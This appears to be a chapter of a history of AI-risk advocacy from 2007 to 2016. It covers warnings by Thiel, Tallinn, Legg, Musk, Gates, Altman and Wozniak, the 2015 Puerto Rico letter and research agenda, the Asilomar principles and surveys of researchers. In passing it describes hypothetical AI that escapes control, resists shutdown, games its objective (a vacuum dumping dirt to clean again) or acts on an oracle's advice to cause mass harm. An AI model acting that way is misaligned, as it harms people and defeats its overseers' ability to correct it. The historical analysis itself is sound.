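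Thiel had ample opportunity to hear the case for misalignment, but it did not become his main worry. In his talk he listed seven dangers and asked the audience to raise their hands for those that worried them. Reason estimated that 5% chose killer robots and 30% chose the possibility that the singularity would take too long. The New Atlantis estimated about 10% and 30%, and reported that the audience laughed and applauded at the response to the second. These figures are guesses by reporters in the hall, and Reason's seven percentages add up to 110, but both reporters saw far more people worried about delay than about robots. Thiel also worried more about delay. He argued that rich countries had borrowed against future growth that only rapid technological progress could supply.

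On a panel that weekend, which The New Atlantis (2009) also covered, Thiel and Yudkowsky both spoke of wanting to save the world. Yudkowsky meant saving it from a badly designed AI, whereas Thiel had just told the audience that he was worried the singularity would come too late. They backed the same institute but disagreed about the main danger.

By December 2014 Thiel's emphasis had shifted. In a transcript posted as *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk, his former PayPal colleague. He answered that the arrival of AGI would be like aliens landing, when the first question would be whether they were friendly. He thought it unlikely to happen soon, so he worried less, but AGI was probably the one technology he found worrisome, because nobody had a clue how to make it "friendly" (Yudkowsky's word).

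### Tallinn and Legg in 2011

Tallinn adopted the argument much more completely. In 2009 a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new investors kept him away from daily work at the company, and he began looking for other important things to do. He read Yudkowsky and met him. He told Edge in about 2015 that he began giving talks on the arguments after "internalizing them, then repackaging them in my own words".

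Tallinn explained his thinking more fully in a May 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient looks for a cure even if the odds are poor. He wanted researchers to build safety tools such as tripwires.

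Neither Amodei nor Karnofsky was convinced. Amodei suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they might not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky asked why a powerful AI had to act at all. Google Maps works out a route but does not drive the car, and an AI could likewise predict the results of different actions and leave the choice to people. Tallinn replied that this arrangement would be unstable, since anyone could attach a simple program that carried out the AI's recommendations. Such a program could repeatedly query the AI for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about misalignment.

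Legg answered a written questionnaire on the risks of AI in the same year, when DeepMind was about a year old. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level at maybe 5% or maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate.

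Legg's reasoning differed from Yudkowsky's in places. He expected the human team that built the first AGI to make it superhuman before it began improving itself, and he thought its later growth could be very fast or impossible. He also doubted that anyone could make AGI safe by abstract analysis before knowing how it would work. His own effort to build AGI may have influenced this view, or he may have chosen that work because he held it. He worried that if mainstream researchers became alarmed too late, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

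The questionnaire reached a small online readership. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Legg turned down a follow-up because the company was not talking to the media. He therefore said little publicly just as famous people who knew less about AI began to speak. His silence is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

### The public wave of 2014 and 2015

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Bednar, 2014). On 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory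 oversight, perhaps national and international. He compared AI research to summoning a demon, as in stories where the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon.

The demon stands for loss of control, but Musk did not explain in this answer how people would lose control or why the machine would do harm. He may well have had Bostrom's account in mind, since he had recommended the book less than three months earlier. His wording was also tentative, though the image of the demon makes that easy to miss.

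Gates spoke in late January 2015, in a question session on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* reports that a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encryption could protect people from it. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned" about superintelligence. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and thought they would be intelligent enough to cause concern a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He did not address encryption or take up the phrase "existential threat".

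Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave by far the fullest argument of the four. His *Technology predictions* listed famous errors about what technology could never do, ending with the opinion of "many otherwise smart people" in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous. In two essays, the first published in February 2015, he called such intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

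He expected the machine to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. He put Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about resources in plain language and added that people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic, but he also wrote that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted.

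In the second essay, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency to monitor companies' progress. He suggested that, beyond some level of capability, developers should work only on computers cut off from networks and a person should approve each round of self-improvement. He also wanted the first superintelligence to be unable to harm humanity and to detect rival projects without interfering with them. He conceded that nobody knew how to build in such rules, and he asked for funding to find out how.

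Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was the last of the four to give a public warning. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question" (Entis, 2015, *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*). He had previously dismissed the idea, but recent advances had made him take Kurzweil's forecasts seriously. ITPro's *Wozniak* quotes him agreeing with "people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk" and predicting that fast-thinking machines would get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently. According to Quartz's *Steve Wozniak says world domination by robots could be thwarted*, he said he didn't know whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on.

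### Who drew on whom

| Person | Date | Harm feared | Source cited | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | April 2000 | Self-replicating technologies, misuse by small groups | Kurzweil, Moravec, Kaczynski | Give up dangerous research |
| Thiel | 2007 to 2014 | Hostile developers, slow progress, later unfriendly AI | None named, but he funded Yudkowsky's institute | Faster progress in free countries |
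| Tallinn | 2011 to about 2015 | Misalignment | Yudkowsky, later also Russell | Safety research |
| Legg | 2011 | Human extinction, by a route he left open | None | Serious study, informed by work on AGI |
| Musk | August and October 2014 | AI that its makers cannot control | Bostrom | Regulatory oversight |
| Gates | January 2015 | Unspecified, decades away | Musk "and some others" | None for superintelligence |
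| Altman | Early 2015 | Misalignment, also deliberate misuse | Bostrom, own experience at Stanford | Regulation and safety research |
| Wozniak | March 2015 | Machines replacing slower humans | Hawking, Musk, Kurzweil | None worked out |

Three of the eight, Tallinn, Musk and Altman, named Yudkowsky or Bostrom as a source. Thiel could be counted as a fourth because he funded Yudkowsky's institute and spoke at its conferences. Gates and Wozniak had only an indirect link, since they cited Musk, who had cited Bostrom. Joy wrote too early to draw on either man, and Legg had looser links to Yudkowsky's circle.

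The four warnings of 2014 and 2015 therefore probably amount to far fewer than four independent judgements, although citing someone is not the same as learning from them. Gates said that he agreed with Musk, not that Musk had persuaded him, and he could have held the view for years. Altman may have drawn on others' ideas more than his one mention of Bostrom suggests. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser (then head of MIRI) for reading drafts, and he referred to "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, which Yudkowsky had made well known. Two of his draft readers had argued against Tallinn's case in 2011, so he was not showing his essays only to people already convinced of the danger.

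Kurzweil's name comes up almost as often as Bostrom's. Joy, Legg and Wozniak all took from him the idea that human-level machines might arrive within decades, but none of them shared his confidence that this would go well. A timetable seems to be part of what spread among technologists, though they feared different outcomes.

Legg had the best first-hand knowledge of AI work, since he was doing it. Altman's first-hand knowledge came from his student days. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but it is hard to tell how much he learned there. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* includes a guess, in an accompanying note, that Musk expected trouble within five to seven years because he had talked to Hassabis. If so, Musk had a source that Bostrom's readers lacked, though Hassabis ran a company whose business was AGI and was not a neutral observer. Joy knew a great deal about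 software, but he wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

### Different dangers and opposite remedies

Only Tallinn and Altman clearly described misalignment the way the academics did. Gates did not say how superintelligence would do harm. The machines Wozniak warned about are closer to Moravec's, which displace people by competing with them, than to Bostrom's, which pursue a badly chosen goal.

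The remedies differed even more. Joy wanted to stop research that Thiel wanted to speed up, and each thought the other's course led to catastrophe. Musk and Altman asked for government oversight, while Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had mainly complained in 2014 that too few people were studying the problem. Altman hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he expected American companies to keep their head start under a little regulation.

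In December 2015 Musk and Altman announced that they would build AI themselves, at OpenAI, and spread its benefits widely, a remedy neither had proposed in these earlier warnings. The blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable about a cheap atomic device that explodes unless its builder gets it exactly right. To prevent any country from monopolising it, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The objection is that sharing a technology widely protects people against a monopoly but makes accidents more likely. It is strongest against someone who believes, as Altman had written in February, that the machine could destroy humanity without anyone intending it.

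Altman may have been sincere in his essays and changed course later, perhaps because he concluded that regulation would not come in time or that a careful laboratory was better than a careless one. Public statements can't settle this, because they show only what a person was willing to say publicly. They are better evidence of belief when the speaker gives reasons or has said the same in private. Tallinn did both, and the odds he gave Karnofsky fit the gloomy estimate he gave Price in the taxi a few months later. Historians have much less to test in Gates's case because he left only a few sentences on the subject.

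### One message in the press

Readers who followed the story through headlines would have seen little of this disagreement. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, which covered the MIT remarks, opened with Hawking's "essay" of that spring and left out his three co-authors, including Russell. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, relied on a report in *The Washington Post*, and Bednar drew on the same newspaper and another website. There were therefore fewer independent accounts of the speech than articles about it.

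Press reports made Gates's answer sound stronger than it was. Quartz's headline said he had joined Musk and Hawking in calling AI scary, although he had neither mentioned Hawking nor used the word "scary". The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) added "super robots" that might threaten mankind. The Week's *Bill Gates* gave the Microsoft founder the headline and said he considered AI a threat to humans. It also reported that Horvitz, one of the company's leading AI researchers and co-chair of the sceptical 2009 panel, had said days earlier that he did not believe AI presented any great risks.

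By March, people warning about AI had begun to cite earlier warnings in support of their own. Wozniak cited Hawking and Musk, and Entis then added his warning to those of Musk, Gates and Hawking. A reader could count four famous names and miss that two of these people had cited a third.

Campaigners also kept a list, in milder language. On 24 March, Tegmark (2015) welcomed Wozniak, who had called the future "very bad for people", to a "growing group of tech pioneers" in *Wozniak concerned about AI* on the Future of Life Institute's website. Tegmark described the group as people who felt "that we shouldn't dismiss concerns about future AI developments", a position that Gates, Wozniak and many AI researchers could all have accepted.

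## The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letters of 2015 to 2017

Tegmark had tried similarly mild wording in the open letter of January 2015, ten weeks before he welcomed Wozniak. The signatories disagreed sharply about superintelligence, and some thought the fear of it was misplaced. The letter came out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January.

### The conference in San Juan

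The Future of Life Institute and CSER organised the meeting, and Tallinn, who co-founded both, supplied much or all of the money. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a page with the full programme, lists him and both organisations as supporters. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences, named only Tallinn as the funder.

The eleven members of the scientific organising committee were six professors, the three founders of DeepMind, Norvig of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz and Selman, one of the professors, had chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, so not every member was already alarmed.

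The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. Historians therefore know who spoke and on what subjects, but much less about what they said. The institute later posted slides from many speakers, though none from Musk. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) reported for *Wired* that Musk had spoken on stage about an intelligence explosion. McMillan found it remarkable that someone so famous was addressing a conference on AI ethics, a subject "long the domain of obscure academics".

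The programme had 15 hours of formal sessions, starting with a morning of overview talks, followed by three hours each on the economy, how and when someone might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The explosion session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", filled Sunday afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and the panellists included Legg, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. Selman was the only one of the four speakers who had publicly expressed doubt about the explosion. Hanson, who had argued against a sudden explosion for years, attended the conference but sat on the economics panel.

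### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the booklet of participants' biographies, has 77 entries. The table lists each person under their main employer in January 2015. Doctoral students, emeritus professors and staff of the Oxford and Cambridge risk institutes count as university people, and founders and investors count under their companies.

| Main employer | People | Examples |
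|---|---|---|
| University | 42 | Russell, Selman, Bostrom, Hanson, Price |
| Google, including DeepMind | 11 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Ilya Sutskever |
| Other company or investment firm | 13 | Musk, Tallinn, Luke Nosek |
| Non-profit organisation | 9 | Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser |
| Unclear | 2 | Neil Jacobstein, Sean Legassick |

Just over half the participants were academics and just under a third worked for companies or investors, but these shares depend on how people are classified. At least seven of the 42 university people worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER, where their job was to study such risks. Moving those seven to the non-profit row would leave 35 academics, fewer than half the total. The booklet is also an imperfect attendance list. The author Sam Harris is in the group photograph but has no biography, and Horvitz and Norvig have neither a biography nor a place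 in the photograph.

Several people from the earlier history attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Yudkowsky and Hibbard, who had disagreed about machines that learn to value human smiles, were both there. Karnofsky's GiveWell sent Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks. The booklet lists Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, but not Thiel.

### What the signatories agreed to

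The institute published the open letter on Sunday 11 January. According to CSER, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then. By the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals, according to an editor's note. The later total of more than 8,000 is therefore a poor measure of opinion among either AI researchers or entrepreneurs.

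The letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that the potential benefits were huge. They also agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could pursue concrete directions immediately. Signing did not require any belief about when human-level AI would arrive or what it might do. The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The closest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

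The drafters also presented the letter as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work. This made it easier for members of that panel to sign, since they could support more research while remaining sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

The letter was deliberately broad, because Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence an existential risk and people who thought one-sided press coverage was casting doubt on the whole field of AI. The second group included Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel who now ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, along with Yudkowsky and Musk.

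The order of that list probably helped too, because an AI researcher who looked at the top would have seen colleagues rather than celebrities. In the version that the Future of Life Institute published in *AI Magazine*, almost all of the first 35 names are AI researchers or heads of AI companies, beginning with Russell and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Tallinn and Musk are 36th and 37th, Bostrom is 45th, Hawking 46th and Yudkowsky 48th. The magazine's editor wrote that the names appeared in the order of signing, but people rarely sign in groups sorted so neatly by profession, so somebody may well have arranged them.

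### One sentence, several worries

The most important sentence in the letter is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It covers both misalignment as Yudkowsky understood it and ordinary software faults. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a mortgage company's system that breaks the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data.

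Selman and Musk had spoken at the same session in San Juan, but within days of the letter they explained it in almost opposite ways. Selman told Popular Science that the signatories were trying to show the press that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought it was a question for "a few people", much as a few theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Musk announced a $10 million gift for the institute to distribute as research funding, and said that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover.

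Some of the organisers put less emphasis on superintelligence than Musk did. When CRASSH announced the letter on CSER's behalf, it wrote mostly about jobs, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars, and said that human-level general AI was still decades or possibly centuries away. Selman told Popular Science that mainstream researchers expected AI to match humans in 10 or 20 years, but only in some abilities, such as speech recognition and vision. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

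Some of those reporters read a good deal into the letter. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, told CNET readers that the experts pledged to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control", but the letter contains no such pledge. The reporters did have grounds for connecting the letter with fears of uncontrolled AI, because the concerns of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, were public. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), a press notice about two professors there who had signed, described the institute as an organisation that aimed to lessen existential risks and was concentrating on human-level AI.

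### How much a signature proves

Signing a broadly worded letter is weak evidence that someone fears superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 AI researchers have this fear, and that 90% of them and 80% of the others would sign a call for robust and beneficial AI. Then 18 fearful researchers and 64 others would sign, so only 22% of the signatories would fear superintelligence, barely more than the 20% in the field as a whole.

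Suppose instead that the organisers write that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that 60% of the fearful but only 5% of the others sign. That letter collects 12 signatures from the fearful and 4 from the others, so 75% of its signatories are afraid. It is much better evidence of what its signatories believe, but it has 16 names, compared with 82 on the broad letter. Organisers who want to start a research field have good reason to prefer the broad letter, even though historians learn less from it.

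LeCun and Etzioni signed the January 2015 open letter without being alarmed about superintelligence. Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He complained to Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field" while investing heavily in it. He also published an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, which *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* rebutted in MIT Technology Review. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads to a desire to dominate. He wrote this more than four years after signing, so it is weaker evidence of his views in January 2015 than Etzioni's complaints are of Etzioni's.

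Neither man had to change his mind to sign. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also signed the letter, had argued that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". So they had supported research on safe AI for ordinary engineering reasons 20 years before Bostrom's book.

### The research priorities document

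The quotation from Weld and Etzioni appears in a longer document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted the document, with comments from Hassabis, Horvitz, Selman, Muehlhauser and many others. It does discuss the loss of control over very capable machines. By a rough character count that excludes the references, the section on long-term priorities makes up about 39% of the version dated 23 January 2015. The part of that section on control makes up about 13% of the whole document, and the passages that name superintelligence or an intelligence explosion make up about 6%.

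Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the technical work into four problems, which they applied to both present and future systems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that the requirements are the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible may dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again.
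- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still correct a system after it has started to operate.

These headings placed the most controversial ideas next to uncontroversial ones. Control covers returning a self-driving car to its driver's control in the short-term section, and Omohundro's argument about machines that avoid being switched off in the long-term section. The paper suggests research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or repurposing. Long-term verification includes systems that rewrite themselves. A result of the logician Kurt Gödel makes it hard for one such system to prove that an equally powerful successor is reliable. Much of this was MIRI's research programme, and the paper cites several MIRI technical reports.

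"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term work without claiming that catastrophe was likely. It compared a modest investment in research to home insurance, which people buy although most homes never burn down. The investment required only a "non-negligible" chance that very capable AI would arrive in the foreseeable future. As a warning against calling that chance negligible, the paper cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Like Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, the argument works only for cheap precautions. It supports a modest research budget, but justifying a halt to AI development would take a much higher probability, or a much larger loss.

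"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" relied largely on quotations to discuss superintelligence. It quoted both the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and the panel's request for more research. It also quoted Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, which said that superintelligences might "threaten humanity". A sceptic could therefore accept the passage as a fair record of an open question.

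Some critics called even this agenda "anti-AI". When the document was published in *AI Magazine*, its conclusion included a new passage that "vigorously" contested the label, as the Future of Life Institute version shows. The letter described the document only as a set of examples, so signing the letter did not commit anyone to every item. The earliest signatories cannot have read the 23 January version, since they had signed at least 12 days earlier.

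### Asilomar and the 23 principles

Two years later the institute held a larger conference at Asilomar, the Californian site where the 2009 panel had met. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among the sponsors. LeCun and Etzioni joined a morning panel on whether and how people would create human-level AI. An afternoon panel on superintelligence included Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell, Chalmers, Selman and Kurzweil. Only Hassabis sat on both panels. Specialists in the present harms of AI, such as Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, also attended.

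The organisers wanted a statement of what the participants agreed on. They collected proposals from existing reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then revised the list at Asilomar, sometimes producing competing versions of the same principle, and the organisers surveyed everyone on each version. They kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Twenty-three principles met that threshold.

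Eighteen of these concern research, ethics and values. They include privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, as well as a principle that the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", are numbers 19 to 23 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

- Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, since there is no consensus.
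- Principle 20 calls for planning because advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth.
- Principle 21 calls for efforts against catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact".
- Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly.
- Principle 23 states that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization".

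The Asilomar principles of 2017 address the risks of advanced AI much more directly than the 2015 letter did, probably because the subject had become easier to raise in front of AI researchers. But only the last principle names superintelligence, and it is mainly about concentration of control. People could support it whether they expected a superintelligence to be obedient or to escape control. DeepMind and OpenAI could also accept it, since it permits developing superintelligence as long as the purpose is good.

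The 90% threshold required strong support for each principle, but it guarantees less about support for the whole set. If a different 10% of participants rejected each of the five longer-term principles, only half would have supported all five. The true share was probably higher, because the same people are likely to have objected more than once. The same calculation does not guarantee that anyone supported all 23 principles. The threshold also excluded any principle that more than 10% of participants rejected, so the final list could not have shown a large disagreement about the danger even if there was one.

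Participants interpreted Principle 19 differently. Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he of course agreed with it, because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from more urgent problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI would become "maximally capable" and to prepare for that.

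After the conference the institute opened the principles to signatures. According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, the signatories included Musk, Hawking, Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Russell and Sutskever, and eventually numbered 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 other people. The State of California endorsed the principles unanimously on 30 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Because the legislators voted on all 23 principles at once, historians can infer very little from the vote about their views on the one concerning superintelligence.

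### Common ground or hidden disagreement

These documents can be read as a record of real common ground. Selman helped to write the research agenda, although he thought superintelligence a minor worry, and Weld and Etzioni had wanted safer AI since 1994. The agenda is also too specific to be merely a polite show of agreement. For example, a proof that a learning system will obey its constraints helps people who fear motorway crashes and may help people who fear extinction.

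A less friendly reading is that the organisers used agreement on research to make their fear look more respectable than it was. They put AI researchers first among the signatories and kept their main worry out of the letter. The number of signatures would then reflect how well the letter was drafted. This reading explains why the press so easily turned a call for research into an alarm, but it does not fit well with the organisers' conduct. They included superintelligence in the attached document, along with the 2009 panel's scepticism. They also invited LeCun and Etzioni to Asilomar and published Weld's objection on their website.

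Common ground is the better explanation of why academics and entrepreneurs signed, but they shared support for a research programme, not a fear of superintelligence. Readers who saw only the names could not tell Selman's reasons from Musk's, and the organisers did not ask signatories to state a view of the danger.

AI researchers were also willing to sign statements that named a specific danger and a specific remedy. In July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 1,700 researchers in AI and robotics signed it, along with over 11,000 other people, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). These weapons were much closer to existing technology than superintelligence was, so the letter's support does not show that an equally blunt letter about extinction would have found as many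 supporters in 2015.

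## Surveys of AI researchers and the objections of sceptics

A survey measures opinion among researchers better than an open letter does, because the people running it choose whom to ask and know how many did not reply. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. Among those who answered his question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of 123 participants thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

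### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and avoided familiar terms such as AGI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

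| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
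| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The summary that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome comes from the bottom row, which depends heavily on who replied. About 115 of the 170 answers (68%) came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise or host. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts and that AGI researchers could be expected to predict that AGI would arrive early.

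The 8% from the most-cited authors is a better guide to what eminent AI researchers thought. Muehlhauser used that figure rather than the 18% in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014. But 71 of the 100 authors did not answer. The average for all 100 would be about 2% if those 71 would have put the chance of catastrophe at zero, and about 17% if they would all have said 20%.

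Some people chose not to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other doubters had done the same, so they pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more replies. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected the machines to arrive later, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three replies were far too few to settle the matter. They compared only the dates, so the check does not show whether non-respondents were less afraid.

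### Etzioni's survey and the dispute over it

Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter without sharing the fear, thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions to AI. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. Walsh lists Hinton, Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks among them. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

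| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September Etzioni published the figures in an article under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together to show that 92.5% of the Fellows put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon.

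Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. Both figures are correct, because the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" count towards each. That answer covered anyone who expected superintelligence in 2045 or in 2500. Russell had chosen it himself, then found it presented as evidence that he saw no threat.

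A more basic problem was that Etzioni had not asked about danger, so his survey can give only an upper limit on how many Fellows feared superintelligence. The 20 who answered "never" presumably did not, which leaves at most 60 who might have.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is true, but more than half of 29 could be as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction. Their own headline, "Yes, We Are Worried", therefore also went further than the data. They were more convincing in arguing that the dates mattered less than Etzioni supposed, since people take climate change seriously even though its worst effects are decades away. Bostrom did not assume in his book that superintelligence is near,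 and he thought the survey's median dates left too little room for a late arrival.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that scientists should judge the risk by data and that his article had offered some, but did not address the objection that his data were not about risk. According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, a fuller analysis by Dafoe and Russell found the two surveys' results similar. Walsh thought the surveys' questions were too different for much comparison.

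Etzioni and Russell disagreed less than a reader would guess from their headlines. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. He denied that it was urgent, whereas Russell thought people should start work on it well in advance.

### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best survey of the decade, conducted in May and June 2016. The survey invited 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to take part. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Bostrom had, requiring machines to do "every task better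 and more cheaply than human workers".

Given the same five outcomes, the median respondent put the chance of "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at 5% and of "extremely good" at 20%. Half the respondents therefore put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more, which is different from one researcher in twenty expecting it. The 5% doesn't show that researchers had become less worried since Bostrom's survey, because the 8% and 18% from that survey are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up.

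Respondents also read a short statement of Russell's argument about incomplete objectives. How many of them shared his worry depends on where one draws the line:

- 5% said it pointed to one of the most important problems in the field.
- 39% called it at least very important.
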